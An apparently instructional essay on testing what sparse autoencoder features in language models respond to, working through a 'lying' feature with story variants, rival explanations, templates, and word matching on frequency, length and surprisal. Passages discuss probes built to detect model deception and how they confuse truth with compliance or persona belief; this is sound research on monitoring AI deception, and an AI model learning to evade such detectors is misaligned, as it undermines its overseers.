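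A testable version of the label "lying" might state that, in short English stories, the feature is active at the end of a character's statement if the speaker believes the statement is false and wants the listener to believe it, and is otherwise inactive. This wording also determines what the test may vary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond to it when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. They rate a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is a selection of activating examples, and as moderately supported if it also correctly predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts with and without the property. Stronger support comes from hard negatives, counterexamples and tests that separate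 the feature from similar ones.

### Finding rival explanations

The top-activating examples are the place to look for rivals. If they really do all contain lies, they will usually share other things too, such as a word, a topic, a register (the style of a kind of writing), a sentiment, a negation or a position in the text. For each of these, the researcher looks for a text that has it without a lie, and a lie that lacks it:

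| Rival explanation | The rival predicts activity, "lying" predicts silence | "Lying" predicts activity, the rival predicts silence |
|---|---|---|
| The words "lie" and "liar" | The liar finally told the truth. | "I've already eaten," said Tom, who hadn't. |
| Crime as a topic | The detective noted the time of the burglary. | "I've watered the plants," said Lena, who had forgotten. |
| The register of political news | The minister published her accounts on Monday. | "I am your grandmother," said the wolf. |
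| Negative sentiment | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | "I baked it myself," said Ruth, beaming, about the cake from the shop. |
| Negation | "I don't take sugar," said Omar, who never does. | "I posted it yesterday," said Omar, with the letter still in his bag. |
| Position at the end of a text | A story that ends with a true statement | A story that opens with a lie |

These texts differ from one another in many ways at once, so they are best used to quickly find rival explanations to test more tightly. If the feature is active on the text about cold soup, sentiment is the first rival to test.

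The way a researcher found a feature can suggest other explanations for what it responds to. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) labels SAE features "deception-associated" if their activations differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions. These features might respond to the wording of the instruction, regardless of what the model then does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises the same problem for "reasoning" features. A feature that responds to a word common in reasoning texts can separate those texts from others, so the paper recommends treating such contrasts as hypotheses.

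Some rivals have nothing to do with any particular word. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes for truth, lying and deception from earlier work. They suspected that in the probes' training data, true answers were often also the more likely ones, the ones the active persona believed, and the ones that complied with what the model was supposed to do. For each suspicion they built a set of texts that opposes the rival to truth:

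- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- For the persona's belief, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- For compliance, the prompt requests the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The reply is either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format.

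On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes fell below chance on the compliance set, with AUROC values from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 there but 0.000 on the persona set, where it ranked every answer the wrong way round. The low values on the compliance set show that compliance affected these probes more than truth did, but truth may also have had an effect. The set can't separate the two because every true answer breaks the format and every false one follows it. Adding true answers that follow the format and false ones that break it would let a researcher measure each effect separately.

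We can never be sure that the list of rivals is complete. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same persona instruction, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on all three sets above but scored 0.171 on this one. Something other than the three rivals must have caused the low score.

### Changing the property or changing the words

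Suppose Anna says "I have the key" in two versions of a story. She is lying in the version where the key is in Ben's pocket and telling the truth in the version where it is in her own. Pairs like this, which change the property but keep the spoken words the same, expose false alarms. If a feature labeled "lying" actually responds to quoted speech, for example, it will be active on both versions.

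Other pairs keep the lie and change the words. With the key in Ben's pocket, Anna might say "I have the key", "It's right here in my coat" or "Don't worry, I never go out without it". If the feature is active on only one of these, it misses some lies. If all the stories were about keys and wallets, a feature limited to lies about possession would pass every test that keeps the words fixed, and a researcher would discover its limits only by rewriting the lies. A feature for quoted speech would pass every rewording, so a label needs both kinds of test.

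In practice it is easy to change the words and the property together. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, built 50 pairs for each of 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese. One sentence in each pair has the phenomenon, and a minimal edit removes it from the other. Two probabilities measure how well an SAE feature follows the edit:

sufficiency = P(active with the phenomenon, given silent without it)

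necessity = P(silent without the phenomenon, given active with it)

For the selected English features, average sufficiency ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across the four branches of linguistics covered, and average necessity from 0.80 to 0.87. Features were ranked by these same measures before being selected, so the averages would probably be lower on new pairs.

The edits also tend to remove the surface marker of the phenomenon. For similes, Jing and colleagues give the pair "Her eyes shine like stars" and "Her eyes shine". A feature that responded only to the word "like" would reach 1 on both measures. To detect this, the set would need a sentence that uses "like" without a simile, such as "Her eyes look like her mother's", and a simile that doesn't use "like", such as "Her eyes are as bright as stars".

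When the property belongs to a word, the closest possible pair differs only in that word. Blott, Gowenlock and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*, wanted to measure how people deal with ambiguous words. Their story about a repair shop ends with an expert looking carefully at "the organ" or, in the control version, "the piano". The rest of the story is identical, so its contribution to the response cancels when the experimenter subtracts one condition from the other. They also needed a looser control with entirely different stories, because one person could not hear both versions without remembering the first. Researchers who test a model don't have this problem, so they can use the closely matched pairs throughout.

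### Choosing the token and the failing result

A statement becomes a lie only once enough of it has appeared. "I don't have the" could still end in "time", but "key" completes the claim. The full stop after it is a good place to compare activations because it is the same token in every version. Comparing the activation at "have" in one version with the activation at "don't" in another would mix the effect of the lie with the effect of the different words.

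Published lie detectors read activations at different tokens. Some use the last token of the statement. Others use every token of the answer except the last five, and the one by Cooney and colleagues uses the "yes" or "no" that follows the question "Did you lie?" Von Klinski and colleagues built their probe on the special token that ends the model's turn, because it has little meaning and is identical across samples. They also adapted an older probe by moving its readout to this token and putting its training statements into chat format. Its AUROC on role-played falsehoods rose from 0.628 to 0.899. They made both changes at once, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the token.

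An SAE feature is inactive at most tokens, which makes the choice of token riskier. It might be active at "key" but inactive at the full stop. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the text would avoid that problem, but it would also pick up a response to "don't" and give longer texts more chances of a high value. It is better to choose the token using a few practice stories, keep it fixed, and leave those stories out of the test. Someone who tries all twenty tokens of the test stories and reports the best one has had twenty chances of finding a difference by luck.

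The researcher should write down at the same time which results would count as a failure. For "lying", a strict rule would count a story against the label if any truthful version activates the feature as much as any lie does. The researcher could then reject the label if more than one story in ten counts against it. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a reader learns very little from one chosen after the researcher has seen the activations.

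### A feature labelled "lying"

The following story tests the label against several rivals at once:

*A guard is looking for a key. It is in Anna's pocket, and Anna and Ben both know it. Anna tells the guard, "I don't have the key."*

The scenario includes the guard because the traditional definition requires someone for Anna to deceive. Without him, Anna would be talking to Ben, who knows where the key is and so would be unlikely to believe her.

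The eight versions cover every combination of whose pocket the key is in, who speaks, and whether the statement contains a negation. Four of them are lies. The last two columns show invented activations for two features, A and B, at the full stop inside the quotation.

| Version | Key with | Speaker | Statement | Status | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Anna | I have the key | truth | 0.3 | 0.0 |
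| 2 | Anna | Anna | I don't have the key | lie | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Anna | Ben | I have the key | lie | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | Anna | Ben | I don't have the key | truth | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | Ben | Anna | I have the key | lie | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | Ben | Anna | I don't have the key | truth | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | Ben | Ben | I have the key | truth | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 | Ben | Ben | I don't have the key | lie | 2.7 | 3.8 |

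Any single pair from this table has a confound. Versions 1 and 2 differ in whether Anna lies, but also in negation. Versions 1 and 3 differ in whether the speaker's name has already appeared as the owner of the pocket. These differences balance out over the whole set. Anna speaks in two lies and two truths, and has the key in two of each. Two of each contain "don't", and in two of each the speaker has the key, so the name is repeated. The negated versions are slightly longer, so their full stop comes later, but this also happens equally often in lies and truths.

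Changing any one of the three things turns a lie into a truth or a truth into a lie. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction: the effect of each factor depends on the combination of the other two. The contrast that measures it is the average activation on lies minus the average on truths:

C = ¼[(a₂ + a₃ + a₅ + a₈) − (a₁ + a₄ + a₆ + a₇)]

For feature A, this is ¼(10.0 − 2.4) = 1.9. The effect of negation, calculated the same way, is the average of the four negated versions minus the average of the other four, or ¼(7.5 − 4.9) = 0.65. So feature A responds somewhat to negation, but the response adds about as much to the truths as to the lies and barely changes C. A feature that only added up separate responses to names, negation and repetition would have a C of zero.

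Feature B also has a C of 1.9, because ¼(7.6 − 0) = 1.9, but it is inactive on two of the four lies. It is active only if the speaker's name is repeated and the statement contains "don't". SAE features can easily behave like this because the encoder sets everything below a threshold to zero, and two cues that are too weak separately may exceed the threshold together. A report of the contrast should therefore always include the eight values behind it. Under the strict rule above, feature A passes on this story because its lowest value on a lie (2.1) is above its highest value on a truth (1.0), while feature B fails.

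### When both characters are mistaken

In all eight versions, the false statements are also the insincere ones. Feature A could be detecting either. To separate the two, the characters need a false belief:

*The key is in Anna's pocket. Anna and Ben both think it is in Ben's pocket.*

The version in which they are right should now use the same wording, "Anna and Ben both think it is in Anna's pocket", so that the two versions differ only in one name. If Anna tells the guard "I have the key" in the mistaken version, she says something true that she believes is false, as Sartre's prisoner does. If she says "I don't have the key", she is wrong but sincere.

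The contrast is now best defined as the average over false statements minus the average over true ones, which in the original story is the same as lies minus truths. The possible features then separate:

| The feature responds to | Both are right | Both are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | positive | positive |
| Insincere statements | positive | negative |
| Statements that are both false and insincere | positive | zero |
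| Negation, or a repeated name | zero | zero |

Suppose that in the mistaken versions feature A averages 0.7 on false statements and 2.4 on true ones, again invented values. The contrast is −1.7, so its sign has reversed. If falsity and insincerity each add a fixed amount to the activation, f and i, the contrast is f + i in the original story and f − i in the mistaken one. This gives

f = ½(1.9 − 1.7) = 0.1 and i = ½(1.9 + 1.7) = 1.8

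Feature A responds almost entirely to insincerity, which is what the traditional definition requires of a feature for lying. A feature that needs both conditions would have contrasts of 1.9 and 0, and the formulas would give 0.95 for each condition. They would give the same result for a feature that responds half as strongly to either condition alone as to both together. The individual values distinguish these two features, because the first is inactive on all eight mistaken versions and the second is moderately active on all of them.

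Even a clear result does not rule out every rival explanation. The story states both where the key is and what the characters think, so every false statement contradicts one earlier sentence and every insincere statement contradicts another. In the mistaken version, the last pocket named before anyone speaks is also the one where the characters believe the key is. A feature that only compared the speaker's claim with the last pocket named would reverse its sign just as feature A does.

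Work on how models track beliefs provides some remedies. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses texts that give an object one colour in reality and another in a character's belief, and randomizes the order of the two clauses. Randomizing the order of the pockets would likewise rule out a comparison with the last pocket named as an explanation. The paper also uses stories that don't state the belief, so the model must infer it from what the character saw. In the key story, Ben could put the key in his own pocket while Anna watches, and someone could move it to Anna's while both are asleep, so that no sentence states what they think.

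Testing whether the feature responds to contradiction with the text as a whole requires lies about things the text never mentions. If a zookeeper tells a visitor that penguins live at the North Pole, the statement conflicts with general knowledge but not with any earlier sentence. Testing for the intention to deceive also requires a separate version. Anna and Ben could be rehearsing a play in which one character is a guard. They would speak the same words and believe them false, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actors who do not intend the audience to believe their lines are not lying.

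### Whether the model follows the story

If the feature doesn't activate on any version, the label may be wrong, or the model may have failed to track the key. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models respond to what characters in false-belief stories believe, but less consistently than people do, and that small changes to a story can disrupt their answers. A small, old model such as GPT-2 is likely to struggle with the key story.

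The simplest check is to add questions about who has the key, who Anna thinks has it, and whether what she told the guard is true. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does something similar before crediting models with an understanding of beliefs. In its stories, one character moves an object, and the paper tests whether the model gives the new location a higher probability than the old one when describing where that character believes the object is. A model can pass this test just by tracking events, but if it fails, its answers about a character with a mistaken belief are little evidence that it understands beliefs.

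Information flows only forwards, so a question after the story cannot change the activation at the earlier full stop, and one run can provide both the activation and the answer. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a pair of sentences only if the model gave the right answer for both, such as "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The equivalent for a model's own lies is to check what it believes. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary role and dropped the question if the answers did not match the facts.

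Dropping stories narrows the claim to those where the model answers correctly, so the results should include the number dropped. If the feature also separates lies from truths in stories where the model answers incorrectly, it may be responding to some cue in the wording.

A model that answers correctly may not have worked out the lie by the time it reached the full stop. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters change the state of two objects, sometimes without seeing each other do so. They found that the model retrieves the relevant information from earlier in the text when it becomes necessary. A model might likewise compare Anna's statement with the location of the key only when a question requires it. A feature for lying would then be inactive at the full stop and active at the answer. But if every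 question were "Is that true?", the answer would be "no" for every lie and "yes" for every truth, so a feature read at the answer might be responding to the word "no" instead of to lying. Half the stories should therefore end with "Is that true?" and the other half with "Is that false?"

### Building sets from templates

One story about a key shows only how a feature behaves on that story, so researchers turn it into a template with slots for the names, the object and the hiding place. With 40 names (780 possible pairs), 30 objects and 10 hiding places, the template yields 234,000 stories, each in 16 versions.

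The best-known set of this kind is BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). It has 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs each, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Linguists wrote a template for each type, and a script filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each item is annotated for grammar and meaning so that the script doesn't combine words that do not go together. Both sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one.

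Warstadt and colleagues had to generate the sentences because ordinary text contains too few ungrammatical ones and they couldn't control what else varied in it. To test the templates, they had twenty paid online workers pick the sentence they found acceptable in five pairs of every type. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. They left out two further types that failed this test. A similar test for the key story would check whether readers agree on which versions are lies.

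Templates can also expand small handwritten test sets. *CausalGym* (2024) starts from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests with fewer than 50 items each. It converts them into templates that vary one property, as in "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "is" and "are" respectively. The distracting noun "senators" stays the same.

Sentences generated this way can be unnatural. BLiMP contains sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises it for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. A larger vocabulary does not necessarily help. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 types with words at three levels of frequency and got sentences such as "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself." They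 had to annotate thousands of new words, and they selected the verbs for some constructions by hand because no database reliably showed which verbs would fit.

Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in their probabilities still reflects grammar. This argument works less well for SAE features. If implausible sentences lower the input to a feature, the threshold may set both activations to zero and hide the difference between the sentences. The researcher would then record a miss that might not occur in natural text. Comparing the values before the threshold, wᵢ · x + bᵢ in the encoder's notation, would show whether the sentences still differ.

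Stories from the same template share a plot and style however the slots are filled, so the analysis has to treat them as related. Writing several templates with different plots and styles adds variety that more slot fillings cannot. One might be about a tenant who denies having a dog, and another about a child who claims to have done her homework. A language model can draft the templates in more natural prose, but it should do so before the slots are filled. If it rewrites the finished versions one by one, it may add a detail such as a nervous smile only to the versions in which the character lies.

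## Matching controls on frequency, length and predictability

In the story about the key, the lies and the truths used the same words, so differences between words could not explain the result. Some labels can't be tested this way. If a feature supposedly responds to names of animals, only the texts with the property can contain words like "butterfly" or "horse". The controls have to use other words, matched with the animal names on everything else that might affect the feature.

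### Word frequency and its counterparts in a model

Frequency is the classic confound in word recognition because its effect is large and many other properties vary with it. Perry (2024), in *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions*, simulated 1,000 experiments for each comparison, using published response times for thousands of words. In one set of lexical decision data, with 30 pairs of words per experiment, responses to frequent words were significantly faster than responses to rare ones in all 1,000 experiments, with a median difference of 127 milliseconds. Responses to concrete words, such as names of objects, were only 27 milliseconds faster than responses to abstract ones.

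The frequent words in that comparison were about 250 times as common as the rare ones. If response times fall linearly with the logarithm of frequency, making words three times as common shortens response times by about 25 milliseconds. So if the concrete words in an experiment happened to be three times as common as the abstract ones, frequency alone could produce the whole concreteness effect.

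Word frequency also affects a model's features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features that respond to a single token. In the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of these features respond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of features that respond to several unrelated things. Words of middling frequency therefore seem more likely to have their own feature. If the animal names are in this frequency range and the controls are much rarer, a search for features that separate the two sets may find many that respond to the animal names but have nothing to do with animals as a category.

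Linear probes can also recover a word's frequency from a model's activations. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained such probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words. The layers where the probes predicted frequency best came earlier than those for concreteness or valence (how pleasant a word's meaning is). A feature in any of these layers could be tracking frequency, and the risk may be greatest in the early ones.

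The relevant word frequency is the one in the model's training text, but outsiders can seldom count it, so they rely on published norms from film subtitles, books or the web. White and Arase acknowledge that these norms are only a proxy, but it appears to be a good one. In their tests, every base model assigned steadily lower probability to sentences as the norm frequency of their words fell.

Researchers have to count length in tokens as well as in letters or words. White and Arase's sentences with very rare words average 7.9 words, almost as many as those with common words, but 14.0 tokens instead of 9.7. Matching them on the number of words would leave a 44% difference in tokens.

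Predictability depends on the sentence. "Sugar" is fairly common anywhere, but after "cream and" it is close to certain. Surprisal measures this:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding text)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a word made up of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, argue that psychologists who control for frequency and length should often control for surprisal too, and point them to *minicons*, a software library that computes it. Surprisal is most clearly a confound when it varies with both the experimental condition and the measured response. Psychologists need a language model to estimate what a reader expects, but a researcher testing a feature can take the probabilities from the model under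 test.

Position matters because a later token can draw on more preceding text. Putting the test word and its control in the same sentence frame starts both words at the same position, but if one word has more tokens, the text after it shifts to later positions.

### Matching step by step

The first step is to choose norms. Many tools give frequency on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words. A word at Zipf 3 occurs about once per million words, and each additional point means a word is ten times as frequent. The next step is to set a tolerance for each property. *LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020), which introduces a software package for choosing words, gives the example of matching length exactly and frequency to within ±0.2 Zipf. Two words within 0.2 Zipf of each other differ in frequency by a factor of at most 1.6.

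Taylor and colleagues also look for a word to replace "butterfly" in a sentence about a man amazed at the size of one. The new word should be learned later in life but have similar length, frequency and concreteness. The package returns "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". None of these is an animal, so they can also serve as candidate controls for an "animals" label. The table adds token count and surprisal, which matter for a model. Its numbers are invented, except for the letter counts. A control must match "butterfly" exactly in letters and tokens, to within 0.2 in Zipf frequency, and to within 1 bit in surprisal.

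| Word | Letters | Zipf | Tokens | Surprisal in the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butterfly | 9 | 4.1 | 1 | 11.0 | test word |
| satellite | 9 | 4.2 | 1 | 11.8 | accept |
| orchestra | 9 | 4.0 | 1 | 12.6 | reject: surprisal |
| champagne | 9 | 4.2 | 2 | 17.3 | reject: tokens, surprisal |
| machinery | 9 | 3.9 | 1 | 15.2 | reject: surprisal |

Taylor and colleagues also expect the researcher to choose "satellite", because it is the closest match that makes sense in the sentence. Surprisal quantifies part of that judgement, which helps when there are hundreds of sentences to fill.

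If several candidates pass, the researcher needs a rule for choosing between them. Perry adds up the differences on all the properties:

D(a, b) = w₁|c₁(a) − c₁(b)| + w₂|c₂(a) − c₂(b)| + …

Here cₖ is the value of property k and wₖ is its weight. Without weights, a property with a wide numerical range would dominate. For example, two words can easily differ by ten in their number of similarly spelled neighbours, which is more than the difference in log frequency between the rarest and the most common word. Perry's procedure picks a word at random from one group, finds the closest word in the other, and discards the first word if that match is poor. It then starts from the other group, so that neither group always supplies the word to be matched.

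The alternative to item-by-item matching is to match only the averages of the two sets, which keeps more words but can hide large differences. For example, two animal names at Zipf 3 and Zipf 5 have the same average frequency as two controls at Zipf 4. A feature that activated most on words of medium frequency would separate these sets perfectly despite their equal averages.

The last step is to report what the matching left over. A convenient measure is the standardised difference, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports it for a comparison of SAE features. The paper compares features in the first quartile of a measure it calls dominance with the other features, after matching them on how often they are active. It repeats the comparison with three tolerances, which limit how far apart two matched features can be in the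 frequency ranking:

| Largest allowed gap in rank | Pairs kept | Standardised difference in frequency | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 points |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 points |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 points |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 points |

A stricter tolerance gives closer matches but fewer pairs. The difference in accuracy remains at every setting, so frequency alone does not explain it. According to the paper, the matched features may still differ in grammatical, positional or semantic content.

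Koller, Müller and Kauschke (2022), in *The Elephant in the Room*, reviewed 116 brain-measurement studies of metaphors and idioms. The studies defined basic properties such as familiarity in very different ways, or not at all, which made their results hard to compare.

### Software for matching

LexOPS automates item-by-item matching. The user specifies the conditions, the control properties and their tolerances. The package draws a random word from one condition, looks for unused words within tolerance in each of the others, and discards the attempt if any condition has none. Its built-in table covers 262,532 English words, and users can supply their own, so a researcher could add columns for token counts or for surprisal in a given frame. Taylor and colleagues rebuilt the word lists of four carefully controlled studies and matched them at least as closely as the originals. If researchers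 publish their code and random seed, others can recreate the exact list, or change the seed to get a new list that meets the same specification for a replication.

MATCH is an older program that also produces matched pairs. According to MRC CBU Language Wiki's *Match*, it handles any number of properties and lets the user weight them by importance, but it needs a correct value for every property. SOS, which Armstrong, Watson and Plaut (2012) describe in *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli*, works on whole sets. It is based on what experimenters do by hand. It starts from a random selection and keeps swapping items to bring the sets closer to the user's constraints.

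These programs search by trial and error because the matching problem is hard to solve exactly. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (Kiss, Gorman and van Santen, 2021) studies the task of dropping items from existing groups until their averages match. This task is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In practice, a shortage of suitable words tends to be a problem before computing time is. Perry started with 2,998 one-syllable words and found only 18 that were concrete, rare and irregularly spelled, even before any matching.

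### Minimal pairs rebuilt with rare words

White and Arase's regenerated version of BLiMP shows how much frequency matters when both texts in a pair have the same frequency. It has three frequency bands, Zipf 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2, and 1.2 to 2.2, each with 1,000 pairs for every type of grammatical contrast. In the middle band, for example, "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" is paired with the ungrammatical "All fitters are toiled by most laymen". White and Arase counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

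Rare words made the sentences far less probable, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the highest frequency band to the lowest, depending on the model. Rare words lower the probability of both sentences in a pair, so their effect mostly cancels. A feature test gets the same benefit if it compares two versions of a text that contain the same rare words, but not if it compares average activations on two groups of texts.

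The cancellation is less complete for some contrasts than for others. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Averaged over six models, accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 15.1 points from the highest frequency band to the lowest, while accuracy on verb agreement across a relative clause rose by 5.0. To reject "are toiled by", a model has to know how that verb behaves, and it has seen few examples of rare verbs, whereas agreement is visible in word endings. A feature for passives could also respond well to common verbs and poorly to rare ones, and a test with only common verbs would not show this.

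The rarer sentences also have more tokens, so White and Arase repeated the comparison with pairs matched on token length. Only a third of the pairs remained, and the average fall in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Token length therefore does not explain the fall. But 2.4 is not necessarily the better estimate, because matching left a different and perhaps unusual subset of pairs for each model. White and Arase treat this analysis only as a check.

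The sentences with rarer words also combine words in more unusual ways. The share of neighbouring content-word pairs that never occur together in a large corpus of American English rose from 17.7% in the highest frequency band to 86.3% in the lowest. Three native speakers judged a sample of the sentence pairs. For the contrasts on which models did worse with rare words, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of sentence pairs in the highest band and 32.5% in the lowest, often because they didn't know the words. When White and Arase kept only the sentence pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' drop on these contrasts shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. So some of the apparent effect of frequency came from sentence pairs whose grammatical contrast was no longer clear.

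### Different matched sets, different results

Even a perfectly matched pair of sets is only one of many that the researcher could have chosen. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, measured how much the choice matters. They had data on how accurately people identified 1,081 spoken words in background noise, and tested three properties:

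- the frequency of the word
- its number of competitors, words that differ from it by one sound, as "bar" and "core" differ from "car"
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among those competitors that are also competitors of each other

For each property they split the words at the median into a low half and a high half. A program then chose 50 words from each half. When testing competitors it matched the two sets on average frequency, and when testing clustering it matched them on both frequency and competitors, to within 0.05 standard deviations. A t-test compared how accurately people had identified the two sets. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times for each property with different random choices:

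| Property | Runs with a significant effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 72.6% | frequent words easier |
| Number of competitors | 53.8% | words with many competitors harder |
| Clustering coefficient | 2.1% | harder in 41 runs, easier in 64 |

Frequency and competitors have real effects in the full data, but a single experiment on competitors would have missed the effect nearly half the time. Liben-Nowell and colleagues found no detectable effect of clustering in the full data, although earlier studies, each with one matched pair of sets, had reported that high clustering makes words harder to recognise. Only 105 of their clustering runs were significant, fewer than the 250 expected by chance at the 5% level.

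The researchers then gave the program the accuracy scores to use when choosing words. For each property, including frequency, it could find one pair of word sets with a large positive effect and another with a large negative effect, even though both pairs met the same matching criteria. Matching therefore does not protect against an experimenter who selects items while looking at the results.

Psychologists usually choose the words for an experiment before they collect responses, because responses are expensive. Activations take little compute to collect, so a researcher who tests a feature can easily look at them before choosing the texts. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts, whether or not they express anger. A researcher starts with 10,000 angry and 10,000 calm texts, picks 100 angry ones that activate the feature and 100 calm ones that don't, and matches the two sets exactly on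 frequency, length and surprisal. The feature separates the two sets perfectly, although it has no relation to anger.

Researchers can bias a test without meaning to if they let the feature's activations influence which texts they use. They might write control sentences one at a time while watching the activations, or drop a few texts on which the feature "behaves oddly". Taking the texts with the property from the top-activating examples has much the same effect, and it also fills those texts with a few particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked "reasoning" features had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. Controls matched to such texts on average frequency and length would still lack those tokens.

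Hiding the outcomes is not quite enough either, because choosing items by hand may introduce bias, as Liben-Nowell and colleagues note. An experimenter with a hunch about which of two matched words people will recognise faster could unintentionally bias the sets, and even a small bias matters when the effect is as small as Perry's 27 milliseconds for concreteness. Someone who has just read a feature's top-activating examples is probably in a similar position, having learned what kind of sentence activates it.

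A program that chooses the items by a fixed rule, before anyone looks at the activations, removes most of this freedom. With a model, researchers can also follow Liben-Nowell and colleagues by computing the activations for every word in the pool, drawing thousands of matched sets by the same rule, and reporting the whole spread of results. The spread shows how much the result depends on the selection, but the sets are not thousands of independent experiments because they share many words.

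### Why a non-significant difference does not show a match

Many papers support a claim of matching with a significance test, reporting, for instance, that the two sets of words did not differ in frequency (p > 0.05). Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found 86 articles in the journal *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013 that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants. Of these, 58 applied significance tests to the properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as evidence that the groups were equal.

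A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but the experimenter already knows the frequency of every word in the experiment. The experimenter needs to know whether these 20 animal names are more common than these 20 controls, not whether animal names in general are more common than other nouns. Subtracting one group's average frequency from the other's gives the exact difference.

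The result of the test also depends heavily on the number of items. With 20 words per condition, a t-test detects a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time, so a substantial imbalance will usually pass as a match. With 5,000 template-generated texts per condition, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is significant about 70% of the time, although it is probably too small to matter. The test does not measure whether the imbalance affects the outcome. In Sassenhagen and Alday's simulations, rejecting materials because of a significant difference could discard half or more of the studies unnecessarily, even when the effect under study was large.

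They recommend matching to a reasonable degree, reporting means and standardised differences without p values, including the remaining differences in the analysis, and using larger samples. In their 2026 advice on controlling surprisal, Trott and colleagues still explain "matched" in the older way, as "not significantly different".

### Matching or regression

Including the differences in the analysis usually means regression. For the "animals" label, the researcher could run many animal names and other nouns through the model without matching them, and fit

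activation = b₀ + b₁ · animal + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · surprisal + error

where "animal" is 1 for animal names and 0 for other words. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much more active the feature is on an animal name than on another word with the same frequency and surprisal. Suppose the animal names have the same average frequency as the other nouns, but are 3 bits more surprising, and the feature's average activation on them is 1.5 higher. If b₃ is 0.3, surprisal accounts for 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the difference, and 0.6 remains for the property itself.

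Regression uses every word, whereas matching discards most of them. Regression can also keep a continuous property continuous. Liben-Nowell and colleagues compared methods on the same selected words and found that a t-test between the low and high sets missed real effects two to three times as often as regression. They recommend larger sets of words and continuous statistics. This advice applies directly to a feature labelled "concrete words", because concreteness comes in degrees. It applies less to "animals", because a word either names an animal or doesn't, so only the control properties can stay continuous.

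Trott and colleagues also favour regression, because surprisal is often hard to match. They suggest fitting the regression model with and without the experimental condition. If the condition significantly improves the fit, surprisal does not explain the whole effect. Psychologists usually use mixed-effects models for this, which also allow for differences between participants and items.

Regression also has weaknesses, and some are worse for SAE features than for response times. The equation above assumes that activation rises linearly with surprisal. Because of its threshold, an SAE feature is zero on most words, so a straight line can fit badly and leave part of the effect of surprisal in b₁. Fitting the value before the threshold helps. The control properties also have to be measured accurately. If a frequency norm doesn't match word frequencies in the training text well, some of the effect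 of true frequency will remain after the adjustment. Finally, if nearly all the animal names are common and nearly all the other nouns are rare, regression can only extrapolate to rare animal names. Matching makes this problem obvious because the program finds no pairs.

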